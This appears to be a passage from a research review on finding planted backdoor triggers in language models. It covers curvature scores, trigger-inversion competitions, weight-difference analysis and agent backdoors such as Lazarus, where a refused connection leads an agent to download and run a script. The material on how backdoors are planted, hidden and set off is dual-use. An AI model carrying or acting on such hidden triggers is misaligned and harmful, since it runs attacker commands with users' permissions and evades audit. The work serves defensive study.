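Without a clean control, the auditor needs another way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues propose examining how a string stops the model from refusing. They hypothesize that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves the mechanism behind it running, whereas a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism.

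They start with a number that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

x is the input, represented by its embeddings, and θ is the set of weights in the last few blocks of the network. h is the vector of activations at one layer and position, and d is the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused requests differ from those for accepted ones. For other payloads, such as a negative tone, d is the direction for that behaviour.

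They then take the mixed second derivative:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The first derivative with respect to θ measures how much the refusal signal depends on each weight. Differentiating again with respect to x measures how this dependence changes when the input changes slightly. M is a matrix, and its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest change that any input adjustment of a fixed small size can produce. The score for a candidate c compares σ₁ with and without it:

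ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A toy model with one weight θ and one input number x shows what the score adds. Let the refusal signal be B = θx. Its derivative with respect to θ is x, and the derivative of that with respect to x is 1, so M = 1. If a jailbreak subtracts a constant from the signal, so that B = θx − 3, M and ρ are both still 1. If a trigger instead disconnects most of the mechanism, so that B = 0.2θx, M and ρ both fall to 0.2. When θx is 3.75, both strings reduce the refusal signal to 0.75, so only ρ distinguishes them.

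In a real model, M is far too large to write out, so Hughes and colleagues estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M and its transpose. Each product takes about as much compute as two backward passes, which makes the method more practical for a shortlist than for a whole vocabulary.

When they plotted candidates by ASR and ρ, most of the jailbreaks (successful strings that nobody had planted) had a ρ above 0.80. Nearly all the planted triggers had an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of 0.80 or less. Filtering at these values would therefore remove most of the jailbreaks and keep most of the triggers.

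The method section of *ToxScreen* sets the cut-off for ρ at 0.70, but the results use 0.80. If the researchers relaxed the cut-off after seeing the data, it may not work as well on new models. The plot also shows only one point for the planted triggers at each of the six model sizes, averaged over the payloads. "Nearly all" therefore refers to at most six averages, which can hide individual triggers that the filter would have rejected.

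The method also assumes that ordinary jailbreaks leave the refusal mechanism connected, but some might disconnect it. Testing the filter on a large set of known jailbreaks, in both clean and poisoned models, would show how often this happens.

In a forum post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG and a variant that took account of the refusal direction both recovered it 0% of the time. The ordinary look-up in the post used a list of 12,000 random tokens and a hand-made dictionary of possible triggers. If the curvature scan used the same list, it again only had to rank candidates that included the trigger, whereas both GCG methods had to search for it.

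It would be more useful to compare curvature with the look-up by ASR alone, since both methods can rank the same candidates. In *ToxScreen*, that look-up put the trigger first in 50% of cases. The post covers fewer models and a different list, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that curvature finds more triggers than ASR. Curvature's value, if later tests confirm it, is in removing false candidates from the list.

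### One backdoor, many strings

These scores all depend on there being a single right answer. Exact recovery is arguably ill-posed, because many strings set off the same backdoor and nothing in the model shows which one the attacker planted.

The objection is strongest for triggers based on meaning. In the Biden models, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The benchmark counts "Joe Biden" as the planted trigger, although that exact phrase never appeared in training. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked on one of these models. They lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, well below the cut-off, so the curvature filter would accept them as triggers. In a sense it would be right, because these names seem to use the mechanism the attacker installed, even though the attacker never chose them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an auditor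 can recover such a trigger only as a class. The accurate finding for this model would be that names of prominent US politicians set off the payload, with the rate for each name tested.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* makes the broader claim that the trigger's exact form hardly matters, even when the attacker used a fixed string. It tests ten alternatives for each trigger, but all are fragments of the original, so the results show that parts of a trigger can work but not that other words can. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 50 questions.

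| Planted trigger | Model | Full trigger | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | Llama-2-7B | 70% | "BadMag" 66%, "Magic" 36%, "gic" 32% |
| BadMagic | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | "BadMag" 38%, "Magic" 18%, "gic" 6% |
| Current year: 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 66% | "Current year:" 58%, "2024" 54%, "Cur" 30% |
| Current year: 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | "Current year:" 60%, "2024" 32%, "Cur" 22% |

The exact form of "BadMagic" clearly matters. Some fragments of the year trigger did about as well as the whole, and with only 50 questions, a difference of a few percentage points means little. The test also has no clean control and no rate for prompts without any trigger. The 30% for "Cur" could be a weak effect of the backdoor or just how often this Llama model answers harmful questions anyway.

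The garbled substitutes mentioned at the start, which came from the same paper's gradient search, are better evidence that unrelated strings can work. In a Gemma model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the planted phrase had an ASR of 37%, while "JefuscomplexContent Atomic" reached 57%. However, the search kept only strings that achieved at least 90% of the planted trigger's ASR on a smaller set of questions. The substitutes' ASRs therefore match the originals' closely partly because of this selection, and an auditor who doesn't know the planted trigger couldn't apply the same cut-off.

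Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for accepting partial reconstructions because an auditor can reject a model if a substitute string works, even without identifying the attacker's string. The argument holds if the substitute passes the check against a clean control. If the substitute is an ordinary jailbreak, it shows only that the model is unsafe in the way many models are.

The substitutes may also help with repair. The pruning method reduces the weights of neurons whose activity changes when a working string is present, about 0.1% of all neurons. The paper is not entirely clear about which strings were tested after pruning, but it most likely means that pruning guided by the garbled substitutes cut the average ASR of the planted triggers from 65% to about 3%, almost the same result as pruning guided by the planted triggers themselves. This would suggest that both kinds of string depend on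 many of the same neurons, although the pruning might also have made the models refuse more in general.

Shen and colleagues found the opposite. After they retrained the "SUDO" model on strings from GCG, the planted trigger still worked. Pruning and retraining are different repairs, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But an owner who repairs a model using a substitute can't confirm that the planted trigger has stopped working without knowing that trigger.

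### Whether the auditor must know the payload

In their forum post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They give two reasons. First, ordinary models have many conditional behaviours that resemble backdoors. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and a search for any string that sharply changes the output would report that prefix as a trigger. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

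The second reason is too strong. Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted triggers that their models had memorised, and Khilar found traces in the weights, in both cases without triggering the backdoor first. An attacker can try to reduce such traces. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost backdoors", in which the model must match the activations and outputs of a frozen copy of the original on normal inputs. For the negative-tone payload, the average ASR was about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. For the payload of answering harmful requests, the average ASR was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors trained without the constraint. These results measure how well the backdoors worked and don't establish that a scanner would miss them. A model can also match the original on normal inputs while having different weights.

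The first reason is better, but it applies more to judging candidates than to finding them. A clean control would eliminate "Respond Spanish:", because that instruction works on any model that knows Spanish. It would not eliminate a harmless condition that a developer added during fine-tuning, such as a tag that makes the model reply in a company's report format. That tag would work on new prompts, stop working when misspelled, and have no effect on the control. It would pass all four checks, and the auditor could clear it only by examining the model's response and deciding whether it is objectionable.

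## What the trojan-detection competitions found

In most experiments so far, the researchers who designed a search method also planted the backdoors it had to find. In a competition, the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the triggers secret, so entrants can't tune their methods to the answer. Four competitions have done this with language models, and they gave entrants very different amounts of help.

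### Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The 2023 challenge gave entrants the most information about the payloads. They received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them and the original model, and had to search for the other triggers. The challenge used models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models.

The triggers looked like ordinary text. Straznickas and colleagues give the example "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", which makes the model respond with a command that would tamper with a Linux system. The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores: recall, which measures how closely the strings match the planted triggers, and REASR, which measures how reliably they produce the payload. According to Maloyan and colleagues, each search could use at most two days on one A100 graphics processor.

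Straznickas and colleagues used GCG, the token-swapping search described earlier, to win the smaller-model contest and come second in the larger-model one. The organisers had trained the models to resist GCG, and GCG's published code did badly against them, but the team's version produced nearly every payload.

| Method, 1.4-billion-parameter model | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
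| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, a related token-swapping search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners changed three things. They began with the objective. The usual score adds up the log-probabilities of the payload's tokens, so a very likely token can make up for an unlikely one. But the contest always took the model's most probable next token, and a single wrong token can send the rest of the output off course. The winners therefore gave more weight to the least likely tokens. If ℓᵢ is the negative log-probability of the i-th of n payload tokens, their loss is

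mm(ℓ) = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(ω ℓᵢ)]

When ω is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As ω grows, it approaches the largest ℓᵢ, which belongs to the least likely token.

In an invented example, the payload has ten tokens. One candidate trigger gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the last a probability of 0.1. Another gives all ten a probability of 0.75. The first candidate has the lower ordinary average loss, 0.24 compared with 0.29, although the model will probably get the last token wrong. With ω = 1, the losses are 0.65 and 0.29, so the search favors the second candidate, which is certain to produce the whole payload under greedy decoding.

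They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time needed to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17. Their third change was to start the search for one payload from a known trigger for a different one. They noticed during the final phase that this made the search much faster, even when the two payloads had nothing in common. Some searches then needed only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the training had connected the backdoors inside the model, but they did not find out how.

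The winners' search produced all the payloads on their own machines, but the leaderboard showed REASR of 97% and 98% because the scorer ran the model on batches of a different size, which caused small rounding differences. The gap between the two GCG rows in the table suggests that a weak GCG result in a published comparison may be due to the settings used. But better settings don't seem to help with finding planted triggers. The winners' recall was only 0.167, and they say that nobody in the contest identified the planted triggers.

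### Why the working strings were not the planted ones

A recall of 0.167 is about what guessing achieves. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they would share some short word sequences with the planted triggers by chance. UAT almost never produced the payload, yet its recall of 0.131 was not far below the winner's.

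The winners' tests help explain the gap between the two scores. They started GCG at triggers they already knew and checked whether it moved away. If a planted trigger is a local optimum, no nearby string makes the payload more likely, and the search stays where it is. Only about 33% of the known triggers passed this test in the final model for the smaller track, compared with 5.5% in the model from the earlier development phase. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one.

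Even an auditor who started at the planted trigger would therefore usually leave it for something that scored better, and one who started elsewhere would have little reason to stop at it. Straznickas and colleagues tried and failed to change the objective so that it favoured planted triggers, and Maloyan and colleagues report the same failure.

The organisers' extra training brought more of the triggers closer to local optima and made payloads harder to produce from random starting points. Straznickas and colleagues call such a backdoor more tightly inserted. A careful attacker would want this, because a tightly inserted backdoor has fewer accidental triggers. It could also help an auditor, because any string the search finds is more likely to be the planted trigger.

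Maloyan (2026) returns to the data for the smaller model in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*. He finds the same gap and attributes it to the number of possible triggers, which grows exponentially with their length. This growth explains why nobody can check every string, but not why searches find working strings so easily in the same space. The winners' tests suggest a more direct explanation for the gap, which is that better-scoring strings surround most of the planted triggers.

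Maloyan also hypothesises that the gap grows with the number of parameters, but his analysis covers only one model size, so it does not test this. The contest's scores could hardly test it either, because at 1.4 billion parameters REASR was already close to its maximum and recall was close to chance, so the gap could hardly widen. Testing it properly would require backdoors that entrants can partly recover in small models.

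Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real auditor would probably lack the exact payloads, the sample triggers and the original model, though they don't claim that recovery is impossible. Maloyan concludes that developers should concentrate on controlling their training data instead of relying on audits of the finished model.

### SaTML 2024: one trigger for every request

Entrants in the next contest came much closer to the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes this contest, held at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply if a secret string followed the request.

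Entrants received the five models, the unpoisoned version of the training data, and a reward model, a separate network that scores how safe an answer is. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The string could not contain instructions or make the model give the same harmful answer every time. A month before the deadline, the organisers told entrants that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English.

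The organisers scored an entry by adding each submitted string zⱼ to the questions q in a private set D of 2,300:

score = Σⱼ (1/|D|) Σ_q r(q, answer of model j to q + zⱼ)

Here r is the reward model's rating, and lower totals mean more harmful answers. The formula does not include the planted triggers, so an entrant could have won with five strings unrelated to them.

The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. Of the 12 valid entries, the team TML came first with −33.4, Krystof Mitka second with −29.7, and the team Cod third with −20.4. The table shows the top two submissions, with the average reward in brackets.

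| Planted trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata (−12.0) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
| A string of digits and punctuation (−7.1) | Same central run of punctuation, different ends (−7.0) | Nearly all the same characters, partly reordered (−6.5) |
| SpyL4bb (−5.9) | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) | A long string with no token in common (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
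| GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.5) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another with only its exclamation mark missing. Both entries contained recognisable parts of the triggers for the second and third models. Neither found any part of the first model's trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant, but their substitute triggers still made that model answer harmful requests.

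Rando and colleagues write that only TML's string for the fourth model did more damage than the planted trigger, but their results include another, an entry from the team A_struggling_day that scored −6.0 on the same model. No submission beat the planted trigger in the other four models. In the 2023 challenge, by contrast, GCG could usually improve on a planted trigger by changing a few tokens. In most of the SaTML models, searching for the most effective string led towards the attacker's own. Heavy poisoning may be one reason, because the organisers used a rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong, and they note that 5% is enough for a successful attack.

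### How much the winners depended on comparing models

Both leading entries relied on the five models sharing a base model but having different triggers, an advantage an auditor would rarely have. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in its model's poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than usual.

TML measured this by comparing the models in pairs. A token whose embedding differs greatly between models 3 and 5 might belong to either model's trigger. If its embedding in model 3 also differs greatly from those in models 1, 2 and 4, it probably belongs to model 3's trigger. So for each model, TML kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons. This left 33 to 62 tokens for each of models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1.

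TML then replaced one token at a time at random and kept each change that lowered the reward. It used strings of five tokens because these gave the best results. Llama-2 has 32,001 tokens, which allow about 3 × 10²² such strings. Narrowing the choice to 62 tokens leaves about 900 million, which a search that improves step by step can handle. A choice of 480 tokens leaves about 25 trillion, which may partly explain why TML did not find model 1's trigger.

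Mitka also ranked tokens by how much their embeddings differed from those in the other models, then used the models' internal representations to order them. For model 5, the comparison picked out only the trigger parts "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the hint that some triggers were readable. An auditor could guess the missing parts of a slogan this way, but not those of a random code.

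TML found its successful string for model 4 with a different method. Without a trigger, models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. This method needs only the suspect model. The string it found had nothing in common with the planted trigger, much like the results of the searches in the 2023 challenge.

Cod's entry gives some idea of what is possible without comparing embeddings. The team combined and mutated candidate strings, improved them with GCG, and looked for those that made harmful answers more likely. Its strings for models 2 and 3 contain short fragments of the planted triggers, but it found nothing useful for model 5, which accounts for more than half of the gap between its score and TML's. Cod took its harmful answers from another poisoned model that the organisers had released earlier, so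 its approach also depended on outside material.

Rando and colleagues think a real auditor is unlikely to have several models with the same starting embeddings and different backdoors, and they ask for methods that don't require such a set of models. An attacker could also remove the clue by freezing the embeddings during training, as Khilar did to make the weights-only test harder.

### TrojAI: finding the model, not the trigger

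In TrojAI, the IARPA programme that supplied models for several experiments described earlier, teams only had to say whether a model contained a backdoor, which is easier than finding its trigger. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The initial aim was to develop detectors, and in 2022 IARPA added the aim of removing backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, hosted a public leaderboard, and the organisers tested detectors on models they kept hidden from the teams. The rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and eventually large language models, which became practical to include after Meta released the first LLaMA models in 2023.

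The final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*) divides the successful detectors into two groups. One group, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large and complex models because the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically.

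Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was, according to the report, arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Several of the researchers behind the methods above were on the programme's teams, including Shen and Cheng, who developed BAIT. A detector can succeed by finding any string that changes the model's output unusually easily, whether or not an attacker chose it. TrojAI's results are therefore good evidence for using inversion to screen models, but they don't contradict the low recall in the 2023 challenge.

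Natural triggers were a problem even for screening. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop them and that an attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers, so a detector that reports one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it. Detection methods that worked on images also often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

The report is more pessimistic about today's large language models. It says the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding to run. This is hard to reconcile with its praise for inversion on larger models, unless "larger" refers mainly to the models in the programme's later rounds. Those rounds also could not cover every kind of trigger an attacker might now use. Reese and colleagues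 recommend combining testing with checks on where models and data come from, input filters, and monitoring after deployment. They also warn that known methods for removing a backdoor can leave part of it behind.

### Jane Street's dormant models

The most recent contest used far larger models and gave entrants neither the payloads nor the triggers. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, published three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each and a warm-up model with about seven billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a paper by entrants in the contest, reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training the backdoors.

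Anyone could download the weights, but the large models were about 600 gigabytes each and few entrants could run them. Jane Street therefore also offered an API, with a daily limit, that returned answers and activations. It did not name the original models, but entrants worked out from the configuration files and weights that the large ones were based on DeepSeek-V3 and the warm-up model on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants had to describe the trigger and the behaviour it set off, and there was no automatic score.

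Jane Street announced the results on 12 May 2026. Two entrants have relayed them, one in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and the other in a correction to an earlier claim of success. Their accounts agree on the main results. About 15 of roughly 100 people found the backdoor in the warm-up. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not reveal them.

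The trigger in the warm-up was the first 15 digits of pi, which was supposed to make the model recite the golden ratio in English words. The trigger for model 1 was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, drawn with the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones. In this game, the number of live neighbours determines whether each cell lives or dies. The model would go through the cells one by one and then print the next board.

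In the warm-up, the organisers did not get exactly the trigger they wanted, and Jane Street said that the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi. In the contest's support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, opened by ricsonc of Jane Street, an entrant reports testing six versions of the digits of pi with two system prompts, 100 times each. The golden ratio appeared in only eight of about 1,200 responses, and never when the model always chose its most probable token. A fill-in-the-blank prompt with no digits reliably produced it. This is one person's test, but if it is right, an auditor who guessed the planted trigger and tried it ten times would almost certainly have rejected it.

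### What helped entrants who had the weights

The successful methods that entrants have described compare the suspect model with its original. One of them, weight amplification, exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_suspect − W_base)

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the suspect. Values above 1 strengthen the planted behaviour, perhaps enough for it to appear without its trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes an entrant's attempt at this on the warm-up. At an α of about 5, the model consistently recited the golden ratio. Lower values were unreliable, and 10 produced gibberish. Knowing the payload, the entrant tried other mathematical constants as triggers and soon found the right one, pi.

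This test takes little effort if an auditor can run the model and has the original version. It doesn't require guessing the payload or searching over strings. But it gives no direct information about the trigger, and the step from the golden ratio to pi relied on a thematic link that a real attacker would have no reason to provide.

The same entrant couldn't afford to run the large models and spent most of the last month comparing activations through the API. This showed little except that models 1 and 2 resembled each other more than model 3. On the last day, the entrant turned to the weights. In the large models, fine-tuning had changed only parts of the attention mechanism. For each changed matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate directions, ordered by size:

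ΔW = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the matrix's input that the change responds to, and sᵢ is how strongly it responds. The entrant compared the strongest directions with the vocabulary's tokens, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, and got a ranked list of possible trigger tokens for each layer.

There were too many layers to read every list, so the entrant looked for layers whose main directions were similar. Layers 3, 4 and 5 of model 1 formed such a group, and tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked highly in all three. The entrant gave the lists to Gemini, Google's chat model, and after a few rounds of testing its suggestions, found that a small grid of these characters made model 1 play the Game of Life. The same grid did not do this on model 2. On model 1, it stopped working when the words "Solve this:" came first or when X replaced O.

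The entrant recovered this trigger under easier conditions than TrojAI's detectors faced, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict TrojAI's conclusion that weight analysis fails on large models. TrojAI's detectors had to separate backdoored models from clean ones automatically, whereas the entrant already knew that the model had a backdoor, had the original weights, and could test each idea on the model. The trigger was also unusually easy to recognise because it repeated two characters many times. In models 2 and 3, the most prominent token in the first layer was the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is of little use as a clue because it appears in every conversation.

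### False leads

The contest also produced a well-documented false success. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 23 March 2026) claimed to have solved all four models. The proposed triggers were system prompts: "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2, and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3 and the warm-up. With each prompt, a large model that had refused to write "I hate you" 100 times agreed to do it. Another participant congratulated Kruger on a complete solution. Kruger withdrew every claim after the results came out.

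Kruger recorded more than 5,000 tests, rented clusters of graphics processors to analyse the weights, and asked five other language models to debate the evidence. The October trigger seemed to pass the check of changing one detail at a time, since none of the six other months or three other years tested had an effect. But for model 1, Kruger's post gives the length of one response with the trigger and one without it, not success rates over many attempts. Anyone who tries thousands of prompts will find some that happen to get past a refusal, and similar prompts will often fail.

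Kruger made a larger mistake by assuming that the organisers had planted the repeated "I hate you" from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments in every model, so he treated the phrase as a sign of a backdoor. He now thinks it was ordinary role-play, in which a compliant model given an odd identity becomes more likely to follow odd instructions. The original DeepSeek-V3 might well have done the same, and Kruger concludes that he needed stricter comparisons with a model that has no backdoor.

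The assumption also affected how he read the weights. He had applied singular value decomposition, which he says was one of the three winning approaches, to model 1. His lists contained many full stops and Os, but he dismissed them as noise and kept "October" because it looked like a trigger. He now believes weight amplification would have revealed the Game of Life payload. The entrant who used amplification on the warm-up is less sure it would work on the large models, whose changes were in the attention mechanism.

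Jane Street's update lists other leads that misled many people. The greeting "hello claude" made the models claim to be Claude, Anthropic's chat model, but DeepSeek models were already known to do this. Jailbreak prompts produced abnormal answers unrelated to the backdoors. Model 3 sometimes replied in German, which was not the planted behaviour either.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a more convincing false lead in model 1, a repeatable change in behaviour that had no connection to the planted trigger. When asked for a function to check a login, the model normally compared hashed passwords, which is safer than storing them as plain text. If the system prompt said "Current year: 2025.", it switched to plain text. The switch required the full punctuation, and the same sentence had no effect in the user's message. The behaviour closely resembles the insecure-code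 backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but 2020, 2024, 2030 and even "Hello." also caused the switch, while 2026 and "bananas" did not.

The same entrant's best candidate for model 2 was a request wrapped in the format of a tool call. The model replied in a tool's format when the request mentioned spring, the ocean or rain, but not when it mentioned autumn, Paris or Tokyo. This looked like a strange but definite trigger until the entrant tried it on model 1 and got the same result, which eliminated the lead. Comparing the two models is a weaker test than comparing model 2 with the original model, because the organisers might have given both models overlapping backdoors, but it needed no extra hardware.

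The contests differed in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most. Still, Mitka's strings, the Game of Life board and the link to pi all came partly from comparing the suspect model with a related one. The comparison pointed to the trigger's tokens at SaTML and in Jane Street's model 1, but in the warm-up it revealed only the payload, so the entrant had to guess the trigger. Entrants in the 2023 challenge also had the original model, but the challenge's 1,000 triggers were mostly made of common words, which may have spread the changes too widely for any token to stand out.

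| Contest | What entrants had | Planted triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Weights, original model, all payloads, triggers for 20 of 100 payloads | 1,000 whole inputs, ten per payload | Nearly all payloads produced; recall no better than random sampling |
| SaTML 2024 | Weights of five related models, clean training data, reward model, known type of payload | One string per model, added to any request | One trigger recovered exactly, one almost exactly, parts of two others |
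| TrojAI, 2020 onwards | Weights of each suspect model, with reference models | Many kinds, in images, text and other domains | Detection only; inversion held up better than weight analysis as models grew |
| Jane Street 2026 | Weights, API with activations, warm-up model; no payloads | Digits of pi; a Game of Life board; two undisclosed | About 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved model 1, nobody fully solved models 2 and 3 |

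## Where triggers sit when the model is an agent

Entrants in the Jane Street contest could type each candidate trigger into a prompt and read the reply. With an agent, the trigger may be in text that no user types, such as an error message halfway through a task. It may also have several parts that must appear in order, or not depend on particular words at all. The table sorts documented cases by what an auditor would have to find.

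| What the auditor has to find | Documented case | Where it sits | Is there a string to recover? | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string in the request | "This task is for Livia." | User's message | Yes | Action |
| A string that turns up during the work | "yml", a file extension | Tool output or the agent's own text | Yes, but a very common one | Action |
| An ordinary event | A refused network connection | Tool output | Yes, possibly in several wordings | Action |
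| An ordered chain | "tq", then words from successive shop pages | User's message, then tool outputs | Several, which work only in order | Series of actions |
| A property of the input | Length above a threshold | Whole transcript | No | Text or action |
| A split or encoded trigger | *DemonAgent* | Spread over the agent's tool use | Only in pieces or in disguise | Text or action |

The program that runs an agent, called the harness, executes only commands in a fixed format. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that a malicious command in ordinary prose does nothing, because the harness doesn't parse it as an action. The format varies by harness; one takes a block of shell code, and another takes a structured record of keystrokes.

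To test how much this matters, Zeng and colleagues planted a file-deletion command in Qwen3.6-27B. The model predicted the complete command in the correct format for 75% of triggered transcripts from one harness, 26% from another, and 40% from a third whose format was absent from the training examples. An auditor who scores candidate triggers against a written-out payload would therefore need the right format as well as the right command. The command can be short, since a few tokens are enough to download and run a script with all the permissions the user gave the agent.

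### Strings in requests and tool outputs

*Watch Out for Your Agents!*, the 2024 paper from the opening section, separates query attacks, where the trigger is in the user's request, from observation attacks, where it is in something a tool returns. Its third category, the thought attack, is defined by its payload, which changes the agent's intermediate steps but leaves its final answer correct. For example, the agent might call a tool the attacker prefers. An auditor who reads only final answers would miss this payload even if the prompt contained the trigger.

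Zeng and colleagues also distinguish query triggers from observation triggers and explain what an attacker gains from each. A trigger in the request lets the attacker choose a victim. If the trigger is the name of a company's code repository, only agents working on that repository will misbehave. A trigger in an observation lets the attacker delay the misbehavior until the agent reaches a particular environment, such as a production database whose host name appears only after the agent connects to it. An outside auditor would have little chance of guessing either name.

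The attack, called Lazarus, edits fewer than ten of the model's neurons without retraining the rest. The query trigger was the sentence "This task is for Livia." placed in front of the request. The observation triggers were strings that already appeared in about half of the agent's runs, either in tool outputs or in the agent's own text. The payload was a harmless command that printed a short message.

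The clearest results come from Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model specialised for terminal work. Zeng and colleagues let it generate freely for up to two responses per run. With the query trigger, the payload appeared in 98.9% of 1,074 runs, and in none of the 2,104 runs without it. With the observation trigger "yml", the payload appeared in 98.7% of 1,009 runs, and in about three (0.14%) of the 2,169 runs without it.

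The results for Qwen3.6-27B come from an easier test on recorded transcripts. The researchers gave the model each part of the payload in turn and checked whether it predicted the next token. With the trigger "django", the name of a web framework, the success rate was 51% when they fit the edit on 23 examples and 84% when they fit it on 2,393.

These observation triggers are convenient for measuring a backdoor but would make it hard to hide. A backdoor that fires on a string found in half of all runs would become obvious within the first few tasks. A real attacker would want a rarer trigger, which seems possible, since a request is unlikely to contain the query trigger "This task is for Livia." by chance.

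Common words also tend to appear in particular kinds of task, as "Django" does in tasks about Django, so a model could learn to respond partly to the kind of task. Zeng and colleagues found some basis for this concern when they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state before the trigger appeared. The classifier predicted better than chance which transcripts would later contain the trigger. If the backdoor uses the same clues, an auditor who puts the right string into an unrelated transcript might see a weaker effect and reject the string.

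### An ordinary event during the task

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration of the Lazarus attack in which the trigger was a routine failure. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the attack, asked a backdoored agent to fix a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

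This was a single demonstration without a success rate. The closest available measurements are from the tests above, which used the same Nemotron model with seven edited neurons instead of ten. But those tests cover at most two responses, so they don't show how reliably a backdoor fires later in a long task.

An attacker who uses an event as the trigger doesn't have to send the agent anything. Servers often refuse connections, so the attacker can wait for that to happen. Microsoft's other example is a date. The company's blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, describes an agent that could run the attacker's code during an ordinary task once 2027 begins. No test that used the real date before then would set it off, and a test environment in which every connection works would never produce a refused connection.

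The model can react only to what it reads, so both events must put a string into the transcript. But the same event can appear in several forms. A refused connection may show up as an English sentence or as the error code ECONNREFUSED, and a date can be written in many ways. An auditor who recovered one form would have to test the others to learn whether the trigger is a particular string or the event itself.

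Lazarus also leaves the model with no poisoned examples to memorise, because nobody trains the whole model on them. Some earlier methods depend on those memorised examples. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, starts by making a model leak them, so it would probably get nothing useful from a Lazarus model. Two of the scanner's developers, Bullwinkel and Severi, also worked on Lazarus.

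The edited weights can still look unusual. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on five measurements of the weights, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. It did not need the original model for comparison. They also had two AI systems inspect whole models. GPT-6 Astra labeled 73% of the edited models as tampered with but gave no verdict on nearly all of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 56% of the edited models and wrongly labeled 41% as clean.

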